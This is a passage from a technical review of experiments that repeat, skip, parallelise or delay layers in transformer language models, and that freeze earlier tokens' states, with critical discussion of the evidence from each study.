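All of these variants remove or disturb part of the normal computation. Another option is to keep the whole stack and run some of its layers a second time. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) reports that a model he made this way reached first place in mid-2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on six benchmarks.

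In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng, who posts as dnhkng, describes duplicating a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. He reports that duplicating a single layer or too small a block did nothing, and that duplicating too large a block made the model worse. He concludes that training produces distinct circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole. These results are self-reported and do not come from a reviewed study. His summary claims a gain on every benchmark, but his results table shows a fall on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

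In his code repository, *RYS* (for "Repeat Your Self"), a block $(i, j)$ means that the model runs layers 0 to $j-1$, then jumps back and runs layer $i$ and everything above it. With $i = 10$ and $j = 17$, layers 10 to 16 run twice. Unlike middle repeat, this method leaves out no layers and keeps the layers inside the block in order. Unfamiliar inputs first arise at the jump, where layer $i$ reads the output of layer $j-1$, a state from further up the stack than any it received in training.

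In a later post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng suggests why duplicating middle layers works but duplicating early or late layers breaks the model. He proposes that early layers convert text into an internal format, middle layers reason in that format, and late layers convert it back. On this account, a middle layer's input and output are similar enough for the model to loop back and run middle layers again.

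His evidence is the similarity between hidden states for 64 sentences, on eight topics in eight languages. In Qwen3.5-27B, after centring, mean similarity is 0.902 for sentences on the same topic in different languages, 0.891 for sentences in the same language on different topics, and 0.829 for sentences that share neither. Ng writes that language identity has almost vanished in the middle layers, but sharing a language still raises mean similarity by 0.062. The test also compares different sentences at the same layer, so it doesn't show directly that layer 10 can process layer 16's output.

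### Independent tests of block duplication

Sun and colleagues had already tried something similar, repeating layers of Llama 2 7B two and three times to see whether internal looping could improve on the original model. The scores stayed below the original's. This shows that a second pass doesn't generally help, though it doesn't refute Ng, whose model was about ten times larger.

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tested duplication in six smaller models on 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 on causal judgement, logical deduction and dates. The last column below converts the paper's percentages into numbers of questions.

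| Model | Original score | With a block repeated | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that duplication consistently helps small models and harms those of 7B and above, but the evidence is thin. Two of the six changes involve fewer than five questions. He counted a response as correct if the expected answer appeared in the text, and the 1.5B model starts nearly 10 points above the 7B model, which suggests that the scores depend partly on how each model formats its answers. TinyLlama's gain looks too large to be luck, but its starting score was 16.4%, so the gain could also come from better formatting.

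Much larger gains appear on small test sets. Panuganti raised Mistral 7B's score on a separate reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6% by repeating a three-layer block near the bottom of the stack, even though duplication lowered the model's score on the 250 questions. The reported scores and changes on the reasoning test are all multiples of 1/17, so it probably had only 17 questions, which would mean the model went from 5 correct answers to 12.

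*RYS on small language models*, a hobbyist's results for Qwen3, has the same problem. It reports a 23.5% gain in reasoning for the 8B model, which would be four questions out of 17, and chose that block from 117 configurations. With so many blocks tried on so few questions, the best one's score is probably several answers too high. This objection applies less to Ng. His repository searches with fixed sets of mathematics and emotional-intelligence questions, so the leaderboard was at least a different test from the one used to choose the block.

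The results also differ on which layers to repeat. Panuganti's method predicts that the best blocks lie in the first 10–25% of the stack or at its very end, where Ng reports that duplication breaks the model. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often found a significant improvement from duplicating the initial layers, though they duplicated only the attention sublayers. Ng also claims that repeating a single layer does nothing, but another hobbyist's *One Layer, +12%* reports a 12% gain from repeating one layer, found in a search of 667 configurations in a small model.

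A more careful test gives smaller effects. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looped every possible block of Gemma 2 2B with a loop count of 3 and measured accuracy on WinoGrande. Every looped version did worse than the original, and some fell almost to chance, which they attribute to the unfamiliar states that looping produces. They then averaged each looped state with the earlier ones, which keeps the residual stream closer to normal. With this change, looping the best block, layers 10 to 13, raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53%.

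That gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.3 points, and they chose the block on the same benchmark. On GSM8K, which they did not use to choose the block, the same averaging raised the score from 25.0% to 26.0%, again within the uncertainty. Random noise of the same size as the loop's effect lowered the score slightly. Most of the Gemma results are gains, so there may be a small real benefit, but Llama 3 8B shows no consistent benefit.

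How a model was trained seems to affect whether repeating its layers helps. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that repeating middle blocks at inference consistently improves depth-grown models, which start training with a shallow stack and gain layers as training proceeds. Ordinary models have all their layers from the start, so this result may not apply to them. None of these studies repeats Ng's experiment at the 72B scale.

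To judge whether layers share a representation, it is more useful to know where repeating them causes a collapse than whether it raises scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study prompted by Ng's post, repeats and skips contiguous blocks and compares the results with the similarity between layers. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gives a small net gain. Repeating a block that spans layer 6, where the similarity between layers changes sharply, makes accuracy collapse. Repetition keeps every original layer, so missing updates can't explain the collapse. More likely, the layers below the boundary can't use a state from above it, or their second set of updates spoils the residual stream for the layers that follow.

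## Changing only what a layer reads

Skipping, shuffling or repeating layers changes the residual stream as well as the layers' inputs. A read substitution changes only the state from which a layer computes its update. If predictions get worse, either the substituted state lacked something the layer needed, or the layer computed a poor update because the input was unlike any in its training.

### Giving one layer an older state

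Zou and colleagues took each layer of LLaMA-7B in turn, gave it the input of the layer $k$ places below, and measured perplexity. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and the unmodified model's perplexity on their text was about 6. For most layers, perplexity hardly changed. With $k = 1$, it stayed between 5.9 and 6.1 for every layer from 4 to 30. With $k = 7$, it stayed between 6.1 and 6.4 for layers 10 to 27, although the input to each of these layers lacked the updates from the seven layers before it. A rise in perplexity from 6.0 to 6.2 is an extra loss of only about 0.03 per token.

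The exceptions are near the ends of the stack. When the last layer read an older state, perplexity rose to 7.5 for $k = 1$, 8.7 for $k = 3$ and 10.6 for $k = 7$. At the bottom, the results are clearer when sorted by the state the layer read than by the layer. In the table, $h_0$ is the embeddings and $h_3$ is the stream after layers 0, 1 and 2.

| State read | Perplexity, $k = 1$ | Perplexity, $k = 3$ | Perplexity, $k = 7$ |
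|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | 868.2 (layer 1) | 16.3 (layer 3) | 8.8 (layer 7) |
| $h_1$ | 6.4 (layer 2) | 13.7 (layer 4) | 8.9 (layer 8) |
| $h_2$ | 14.1 (layer 3) | 11.2 (layer 5) | 8.3 (layer 9) |
| $h_3$ | 6.1 (layer 4) | 6.2 (layer 6) | 6.3 (layer 10) |

Making a layer read $h_0$, $h_1$ or $h_2$ nearly always does clear damage, but making it read $h_3$ does almost none. For example, perplexity is 6.1 when layer 9 reads $h_6$, but 8.3 when it reads $h_2$. Layer 9 apparently needs something that layer 2 adds to the stream, rather than recent input as such, and so do the other layers in the table. Layer 2 itself can read $h_1$ without clear damage, which makes sense because it can't depend on its own update.

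Zou and colleagues say the bottom layers are sensitive because their inputs differ more from one layer to the next and because their errors spread through all the layers above. The spread of errors probably matters a lot for layer 1, whose faulty update reaches 30 later layers. But it can't explain the jump between $h_2$ and $h_3$, since layers 9 and 10 have almost the same number of layers above them.

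Repeating the test on MMLU, a broad exam of factual and academic knowledge, gave a similar pattern. This is a weak check because the unaltered model scored 33.4% without examples in the prompt, only about eight points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Running layers in pairs

Running two neighbouring layers in parallel and summing their updates is a read substitution with $k = 1$ in the upper layer, since the lower layer still reads its normal input. Compared with the normal model, the pair therefore loses only

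$$f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)) - f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$$

which is the dependence term $D_2$ from the analysis of swaps. A deletion loses a whole update as well, so it's unsurprising that Calvo González and colleagues found deleting a layer to be more harmful than running two in parallel. (Merging neighbouring layers by averaging their weights did about as badly as deletion.)

Running layers 4 to 29 of Llama 2 7B as 13 parallel pairs cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.1, an extra loss of 0.38 per token, or about 0.03 for each pair. Running a single block of about ten layers, from 17 to 27, in parallel raised perplexity slightly more, to 9.3, even though it left 23 sequential steps. The upper layer in a pair misses one update, while the top layer of a ten-layer block misses nine. Groups of three also did worse than pairs.

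In Zou and colleagues' method, groups of two or four layers share an input, but with one correction. All the attention sublayers in a group finish before any of its MLPs start, so the MLPs can use the attention outputs of lower layers in the group. For a pair, with $a_\ell$ and $a_{\ell+1}$ as the two attention outputs, the upper MLP computes

$$m_{\ell+1} = \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(\text{Norm}(h_\ell + a_\ell + a_{\ell+1}))$$

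The upper MLP is then missing only the lower MLP's output, while the upper attention sublayer still receives none of the lower layer's update. Zou and colleagues call this correction bypassing. In the main experiments, each MLP receives the attention output of one lower neighbour.

The table gives the average score on ten tests, before and after a light round of fine-tuning on 0.5 billion tokens.

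| Model (layers) | Layers in groups | Group size | Original | No retraining | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (32) | 12–29 | 2 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 63.2 |
| | 14–29 | 4 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-13B (40) | 10–37 | 2 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| | 14–37 | 4 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| LLaMA-33B (60) | 10–57 | 2 | 71.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| | 18–57 | 4 | 71.7 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

The 60.2 average for LLaMA-7B includes a HellaSwag score of 54.9, which looks wrong because the more drastic version, with groups of four, scored 70.5 on the same test. If the 54.9 is an error and the true score was in the low 70s, the average would be about 62.

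Fine-tuning recovers much of the loss in most of these models but never all of it, and the recovery is uneven across benchmarks. For LLaMA-33B with pairs, the average ends up 2.5 points below the original, but MMLU ends up 7.7 points below, at 50.5 instead of 58.2.

Bypassing, which gives each MLP the attention outputs of all lower layers in its group, helps only a little. With groups of four in LLaMA-7B, it raised the average score from 60.9 to 61.5, compared with 65.0 for the original model. Most of the remaining loss must come from the missing MLP outputs and the old inputs to attention, which bypassing doesn't fix.

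### Where the pairs start to hurt

In the single-layer test, each layer from 4 to 30 could read a state one layer old with almost no loss, but the loss can be larger when many layers do so at once. In LLaMA-7B, starting the pairs at layer 8 instead of layer 12 lowered the fine-tuned average from 63.2 to 60.6, although layers 8 to 11 had shown no measurable sensitivity at $k = 1$ when tested individually. Extending the pairs from layer 23 up to layer 29 lowered the average by only 0.2, even though this added more layers. Effects too small to appear in a rounded perplexity can add up, and each pair also reads a stream that the pairs below it have already changed.

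Calvo González and colleagues saw a sharper boundary in MMLU scores. Their fast implementation differs slightly from plain parallel execution. It gives both MLPs the same input, $h_\ell + a_\ell + a_{\ell+1}$, because this is more efficient on GPUs. The lower MLP therefore receives the upper layer's attention output, which it never received in training. The two MLPs also share one set of normalisation weights, the average of the originals, which gave better perplexity than keeping the two sets separate.

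In Llama 2 7B, pairing layers 14 to 27 lowered MMLU only slightly, from 45.8% to 45.3%. Also pairing layers 12 and 13 lowered it to 40.8%, and adding layers 10 and 11 lowered it to 35.2%. HellaSwag fell much less over the same two steps, from 76.7% to 75.8% and then 73.7%. The 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B also lost MMLU accuracy mainly when earlier layers were paired. It scored 54.8% with pairs from layer 15 to 24, close to the original 56.1%, but 46.9% when the pairs started at layer 13 and 31.1% when they started at layer 9.

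The layers just below the middle may retrieve facts and need to do so in order, but the test format might also matter. MMLU usually has the model answer with a letter, so the model has to match its answer to a label in the prompt, while HellaSwag compares the probabilities of whole continuations. A model could therefore do worse on MMLU because it can no longer match answers to labels, even if it can still retrieve the facts.

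Fine-tuning the paired layers of Llama 3.2 3B raised MMLU from 46.9% to 53.0% after 8,192 training steps. Longer training didn't help further.

### Half a layer out of date

Zhang and colleagues apply a shorter delay to every sublayer in the altered part of the stack. If $x_i$ is the stream after sublayer $i$, counting attention and MLP sublayers separately, and $g_i$ is what sublayer $i$ computes, then

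$$x_{i+1} = x_i + g_{i+1}(x_{i-1})$$

In terms of whole layers, this means

$$a_\ell = \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

The input to attention leaves out the output of the MLP just below it, and the input to the MLP leaves out the attention output of its own layer. The experiment used this wiring in the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 16 to 31, and tested the model before and after retraining. HumanEval+ in the table is a coding test.

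| Test | Original | No retraining | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.3 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80.0 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| IFEval | 52.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.4 | 30.5 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.0 | 10.5 | 86.8 |

Without retraining, a delay of only half a layer lowers the multiple-choice scores by a few points, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, collapses. One likely reason is that errors accumulate when the model writes its own text. If a solution takes 100 tokens and each token has an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake, only 13% of previously correct solutions would still be correct, which is close to the observed result. The same error rate would have little effect on a multiple-choice test. IFEval also requires written answers but tolerates small mistakes, and its score falls by only six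 points.

Most of the evidence in this section has a serious limitation, which is that it doesn't test long written solutions. Zou and colleagues' ten tests and all the tests in Calvo González and colleagues' main comparison have the model choose among given answers or predict a single word. Neither group reports results on GSM8K, so the mild losses they found might not carry over to longer answers.

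After two passes over 3 billion tokens of instruction data, the retrained model matches the original on most tests. Part of the improvement may come from the data, since the retrained model scores seven points higher than the original on IFEval. A fairer comparison would also train the unaltered model on the same data. When the wiring was extended down to layer 12, the GSM8K score was 76.2% even after retraining. Zhang and colleagues avoided the lower layers because changing them could destroy knowledge that is hard to recover without large-scale retraining.

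Models lose less performance when they train with the delay from the start. With 1.2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the delayed model had a perplexity of 18.4 on Wikipedia text, against 18.5 for a standard model. With 3.5 billion parameters, the delayed model had a perplexity of 14.9 and the standard model 14.5. At both sizes, the standard model's average score on six tests was about one point better.

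In the delayed model, each sublayer doesn't read the output of the one immediately before it, so the longest chain of sublayers that build on one another is half as long as in a standard model. The delayed model still does nearly as well, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't need every step of the chain, at least for these sizes and tests.

Zou and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained from the start with layers 2 to 11 in parallel pairs. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 81.4, compared with 56.2 for the standard model. Training the standard model first and then pairing its layers gave 73.5. The pairing also shortens the chain by nearly half, but this model is much smaller and had only seven sequential steps left, which may have been too few.

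Another experiment delayed only the MLPs' input by half a layer. Each MLP in layers 12 to 29 of LLaMA-7B read $h_\ell$ without its own layer's attention output, and the average score was 63.7, compared with 65.0 for the original model.

### Withholding the oldest updates

All of these experiments withhold recent updates. It's also possible to withhold the old ones, so that each layer reads only what the last $k$ layers wrote:

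$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f_n\left(\sum_{i=n-k}^{n-1} f_i\right)$$

where $f_i$ inside the sum stands for the update that layer $i$ has already added. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the model's output stays practically the same. A horizon of 5, for instance, would mean that layers need nothing directly from more than five layers back. Older information could still reach them, but only if some layer in between had read it and written it again.

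The GitHub user UFO-101 published code that runs this test on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, using 100 passages of up to 100 tokens each from the Pile. The code replaces each withheld output with its average over the passages at that token position. This keeps the layer's input closer to its normal form than setting the output to zero would.

The loss falls smoothly from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons towards the normal 3.14 at the longest. (Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8.) It falls fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers. A layer in this model clearly uses much more than the last few updates. The same test on the 12-layer GPT-2 small showed no sign of a horizon, perhaps because the model is too shallow to have one.

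The curve exaggerates how quickly old updates lose their importance, because a longer horizon also restricts fewer layers. With $k = 25$, layers 0 to 25 read everything they normally would, and only the top 22 layers miss any updates. GPT-2 XL has 1,128 pairs of layers in which the later layer normally reads the earlier layer's update. A horizon of 10 removes 703 of these connections, and a horizon of 25 removes 253. The loss would therefore approach normal at long horizons even if old updates mattered as much as recent ones.

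One could remove this confound by choosing a maximum horizon, such as 20, and limiting only layers 20 and above. Every horizon up to 20 would then restrict the same layers, but the test would not cover the layers below 20.

The code also applies the same limit to the final readout, so with a horizon of 10 the output matrix receives only the last ten layers' updates, plus averages. This removes earlier layers' direct contributions to the prediction rather than changing what a layer reads, and it probably causes part of the high loss at short horizons.

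### Why an older state resembles the current one

Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the inputs of different layers in LLaMA models and found that it rises with depth and is higher in larger models. They attribute this to each new update becoming small relative to the growing sum. This is broadly right, but the size of the updates only partly explains the similarity.

Suppose an update is $r$ times as long as the stream, and has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. The similarity between the states before and after is then

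$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

If an update is at right angles to the stream ($c = 0$), the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is 0.995 when the update is a tenth of the stream's length, and 0.958 when it is three tenths. If the update points along the stream ($c = 1$), the similarity is 1 whatever the update's size, and normalisation completely removes its effect on what the next layer reads.

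In GPT-2 XL, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. To produce this growth, an update would have to be 4.5% as long as the stream if it pointed in the same direction, or 30% as long if it were at right angles. The measured sublayer outputs fall between these lengths, so they must point partly along the stream. This makes neighbouring states more similar than the size of the updates alone would suggest.

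The growth in GPT-2 XL also explains why old updates fade. Its layers write larger updates as the stream grows, so recent updates don't become negligible with depth. An old update stays the same size, though, while the stream around it keeps growing. After 10 layers of 4.5% growth its relative size is down to 64%, and after 25 layers to 33%. This is a slow decline, which fits the gradual curve in the horizon test. (One proposed reason for the growth is that normalisation makes old content hard to erase precisely, so it's easier for a layer to drown it out.)

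Growth at a constant rate therefore explains the effect of withholding old updates better than the effect of withholding recent ones. For recent updates, the important quantity is the relative size $\lVert f_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert / \lVert h_\ell \rVert$, which Csordás and colleagues measured in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the stack, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention.

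They suggest that this imbalance begins before training. Because each sublayer normalises its input, all sublayers initially produce outputs of about the same expected size, while the norm of the stream grows with depth. Training could compensate by giving the later layers larger weights, but most training procedures include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. After the earliest layers, updates in the first half tend to point against the stream and seem to erase some of its content, while updates in the second half tend to point along it. A layer in the second half that doesn't receive a recent update therefore misses a small, partly redundant change. A layer in the first half would miss a larger change and could read content that the previous layer had just removed.

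This fits the results for parallel pairs, which hurt performance considerably when the pairs extend much below the middle. It fits the single-layer results less well, since almost every layer of LLaMA-7B from layer 4 upwards can read a state one layer old with little harm. The results also come from different models, and nobody seems to have measured both relative update size and the effect of read substitution in the same model.

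Similar inputs don't guarantee similar updates either, because a layer may depend strongly on one small part of its input. Csordás and colleagues tested this by withholding a single earlier layer's contribution from one later layer and measuring how much the later layer's update changes. For layer $s$ and a later layer $\ell$, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell - f_s(h_s)) \rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert}$$

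This works for any earlier layer, and no other layer receives the changed input. The largest effects belong to particular pairs of layers, which aren't necessarily close together. When Csordás and colleagues looked only at effects on later tokens, a few isolated pairs stood out. They interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, similar to induction heads, which are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. An old input may therefore have little effect on a middle layer on average, even if that layer relies on one specific layer for a rare task.

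### Letting layers choose which states to read

In a standard transformer, each layer can read only the current residual stream. In *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained models in which attention can also read states from earlier layers, a method they call Layer-Integrated Memory (LIMe).

In attention, each token position computes a query, which the model compares with a key at that position and every earlier one. The matches determine how much of each position's value vector to copy. LIMe computes the queries from the current stream as usual, but each attention head, one of several parallel units in the sublayer, takes its keys and values from a mixture of states:

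$$Z = \sum_{m=0}^{\ell} \alpha_m h_m, \qquad \alpha_m \geq 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

The model learns the weights $\alpha_m$ separately for each layer and head. In the static version they're the same for every token, and in the dynamic version they depend on the current state. A standard transformer is the special case in which $\alpha_\ell = 1$.

Since every state is a sum of updates, the mixture is equal to

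$$Z = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{m > i} \alpha_m$$

where $f_i$ is again the update that layer $i$ added. The weight $w_i$ can only stay the same or fall as $i$ increases. So LIMe can turn down recent updates relative to old ones, but never the reverse. It amounts to a gradual, learned read substitution for keys and values, and it can't reproduce the horizon test, which removes the old updates and keeps the recent ones.

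Gerasimov and colleagues trained models of about 1.2 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Heads in the middle layers give most weight to the current state, while heads in later layers rely more on earlier states. In the static version, layers 10 to 15 weight $h_{10}$ heavily, which for layer 15 is five updates behind the current state. In the dynamic version, the last layer gives most weight to the states after layers 1 to 3. Some heads in later layers still mainly use the current state.

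These weights may overstate how much the late layers depend on early states. The formula mixes the states without rescaling them. If later states have larger norms, as in most models, an early state with half the weight makes up less than half of the mixture.

The gain in test scores is small. The average over eight tests rises from 57.7% for the standard model to 58.3% for the static version and 58.4% for the dynamic one. The dynamic version does worse than the standard model on two of the eight. The evidence from training is more convincing. LIMe reaches a lower training loss for the same amount of computation. The static version also has a lower loss in models with 32, 64 and 128 layers, and its advantage is clearest at 128.

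Late layers may benefit from reading earlier states because the current stream no longer represents the original tokens distinctly. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell apart "is", "are", "was" and "were" from the value vectors at each layer, using 1,668 occurrences of each word. In the later layers, the classifier was almost always right for LIMe but much less accurate for the standard model. A late layer that reads keys and values from an earlier state can recover which word was at a position, even after the layers in between have replaced much of that information with predictions about what comes next.

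## Freezing earlier tokens at a lower layer

A layer has two inputs: the residual stream at its own position and, through attention, the states of earlier tokens. Most of the read substitutions described so far replaced both with outdated versions. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (*Attend First, Consolidate Later*, 2024) change only what a layer reads from earlier tokens, without retraining the model. They find that what the upper layers compute for those tokens often makes little difference to the answer.

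### What freezing changes

Let $h_\ell[i]$ be the stream at token position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and let $n$ be the current position, from which the model predicts the next token. Freezing at layer $k$ sets

$$h_\ell[i] = h_k[i] \qquad \text{for all } i < n \text{ and } \ell > k$$

Suppose a 32-layer model answers "What is the capital of Italy?" with $k = 16$. Layers 0 to 15 run normally at every position. From layer 16 upwards, only the stream at the last position keeps changing. Layer 20 uses its own weights to compute the query from the current $h_{20}[n]$, but the key and value for "Italy" from $h_{16}$. By layer 31, the state for "Italy" is missing 15 updates. When the model generates a token and moves to the next position, the state at the previous position also reverts to $h_{16}$.

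Freezing is therefore the same as skipping layers $k$ and above, but only at earlier positions. The frozen states are exactly what layer $k$ normally receives, because nothing below it has changed, and the current position still gets an update from every layer. (Some systems for faster text generation create the same situation. They let easy tokens stop at a low layer, so a later token that needs more layers has to read their unfinished states.)

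Ben Artzy and Schwartz also replace the earlier states at layer $k$ with noise and let the remaining layers run normally. The noise is either a random vector of the same length as the original state or the original state with its numbers shuffled. If the model still answers correctly, it needed nothing from the earlier tokens above layer $k$. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the current position loses information and also copies in some of the noise.

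### How far up the stack earlier tokens matter

Ben Artzy and Schwartz tested three 32-layer models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B, on naming capital cities, answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so the researchers used Llemma-7B, which was trained further on mathematics, for sums with single-digit answers, such as "1 + 2 + 3 =". The table shows the lowest layer at which the change can start with the altered model still matching the original.

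| Task (test size) | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals (194 questions) | About layer 15 in all three models | About layers 20–25 |
| Arithmetic (110 two-term, 1,210 three-term sums) | Layer 16 | Top 10% of layers only |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions) | Llama 2: layers 18–20; Yi: 25; Mistral: 30 | Llama 2: layers 25–27; Yi and Mistral: never |
| Summaries (100 articles) | Llama 2: about layer 20; Yi: near the top; Mistral: close, but never equal | Yi: near the top; Llama 2 and Mistral: clearly worse |

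On the capitals task, accuracy is close to chance when the change starts below a critical layer and improves sharply at that layer. The critical layer ranges from 8, for freezing in Llama 2, to 25, for shuffled states in Yi. On arithmetic, accuracy improves more gradually.

Some of these test sets are small. If a model gets about 90% of the 194 capitals right, the standard error is about two points. For the 110 two-term sums, of which Llemma solves about 80%, it's nearly four points. The jumps from chance to near-normal accuracy are far larger than these errors, but there could still be a loss of a few points where the result is "no loss".

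Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the models work in two phases: the lower layers gather information from earlier tokens, then the upper layers mostly process it at the current position. The capitals results broadly fit this, but freezing becomes harmless at a lower layer than noise does. At layer 16, the models still work with frozen states but not with noise, so the layers just above must still be reading the earlier tokens, and the information they use must already be there at layer 16. The models therefore seem to finish their useful work on the earlier tokens some layers before they stop reading them.

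Mistral's SQuAD result fits less well. The model with frozen earlier tokens matches the original only when they are frozen after layer 30 of 32, so nearly all the layers change those tokens in ways that affect the answers. A paragraph may need more processing than a one-line question, since the model has to work out how its parts relate. But this can't fully explain the result, because Llama 2 manages the same task with states frozen at layer 20 or slightly lower. The turning point evidently depends on both the model and the task.

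### Replacing Italy with France

Noise is unlike anything a layer receives in training, and a frozen state differs from what the layers well above it were trained on. Ben Artzy and Schwartz avoid this problem by using a state from the same layer on another prompt. While the model processes "What is the capital of Italy?", they replace the state of "Italy" at some layer with that of "France". They pair only countries whose names have the same number of tokens.

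Each model has a clear turning point about two thirds of the way up the stack. The model answers "Paris" if the replacement happens below this point and "Rome" if it happens above. The "Paris" answers are informative because the words after "Italy" have already had many layers to copy the original country. Either they haven't copied it, or the model relies mainly on the state at the country's own position.

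The "Rome" answers are slightly weaker evidence that the model has stopped using earlier tokens, since it might still get information about "Italy" from other positions. This is less likely because the noise test, which replaces the states at all earlier positions, becomes harmless at a similar depth.

### Arithmetic without attention

Ben Artzy and Schwartz also remove the attention sublayer from every layer above a chosen point, leaving only the MLPs. On capitals, SQuAD and summarization, this has about the same effect as shuffling the earlier states. On arithmetic, accuracy falls to chance wherever the removal starts. They suggest that the model needs attention up to the last layer because every token in a sum is critical.

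The noise results count against this explanation. Random vectors contain no information about the numbers in the sum, yet Llemma does about as well as normal when random vectors replace the earlier tokens' states in the top 10% of layers. If removing attention from the same layers reduces accuracy to chance, the cause can't be lost information about the numbers. Attention at a token also uses that token's own state, and later layers may depend on the update it normally adds there.

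Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *All for One*. They tested how little attention Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers from 0 to 100. They replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with an average over many sums that had the same token in the same place. The average keeps what the model generally does with that token but removes everything specific to the other numbers. Accuracy stayed high with 15 layers replaced and collapsed with 16.

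They then let the last token attend to the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. In all later layers, it could attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens every text. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Removing attention to the marker severely damaged performance, even though the marker contains nothing about the sum. Attention heads often put much of their weight on the marker, and the model seems to depend on this to work normally.

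So for addition, at least in Llama-3-8B, the lower half of the layers can process each number separately, and the transfer of information between tokens takes only two layers. Each number is a single token, so the early layers don't have to combine word pieces. The same arrangement works less well for some other operations. In multiplication, it reproduces only 71% of the full model's correct answers in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B.

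An experiment with a gentler kind of noise also suggests that the noise itself caused part of the disruption in Llemma. Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a basic arithmetic question and replaced the state of one token at a time with an average state from many texts. Replacements up to about the middle layer affected the answer, while those above it had very little effect. This is a single example in a different model, but it agrees better with the freezing results for arithmetic than with the noise results.

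### Skipping one layer at earlier positions

Csordás and colleagues also ran roughly a single-layer version of freezing on Llama 3.1 70B. Freezing at layer $k$ skips every layer from $k$ upwards at earlier positions, but they skipped only one layer, at a random position in a text and all positions before it. They then measured, only at later positions, how much each later layer's update changed relative to its normal size and how much the output probabilities changed.

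Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had hardly any effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The same layers matter for the prediction at the position where they are applied. They seem to help predict the next token there, and they produce little that later tokens use.

Both studies find the change at about half depth, although they use different models, tasks and measures. Each also addresses a weakness of the other. Skipping one layer at a time could miss small effects that add up, but freezing removes all the upper layers' work on earlier tokens at once, and on several tasks the answers stay the same. Freezing could change a great deal inside the model without changing a short answer, but Csordás and colleagues measured internal changes directly.

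The experiment again uses only ten GSM8K problems. The reported values are the largest effects found at any position in any problem, so a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. This partly makes up for the small sample and makes the low values more convincing, but ten problems of one kind can't reveal a mechanism that the model uses only for, say, long documents.

The pattern is similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and weaker in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In Qwen3 32B, late layers also have little effect on later positions, but early layers seem to work on each position without building on what earlier positions have computed. Information starts to move between positions at around layer 40 of 64, mostly in a single layer. This resembles what Mamidanna and colleagues found for addition, where the model briefly transfers information between tokens after many layers of work on each token separately.

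### Freezing only the prompt

Freezing can also save time, because a model that doesn't run its upper layers on a long prompt can start answering sooner. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) skips about the top third of the layers for every prompt token except the last. The skipped layers still compute keys and values for those tokens, but from each token's state after the last layer it went through, as in freezing. The last prompt token and the answer tokens go through all the layers, so this version is milder than Ben Artzy and Schwartz's.

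Without retraining, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 79.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 55.7 to 53.5 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Gemma-3-12B lost about 0.1 points on average over twelve tests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images, freezing more of the layers affected GSM8K and HotpotQA differently.

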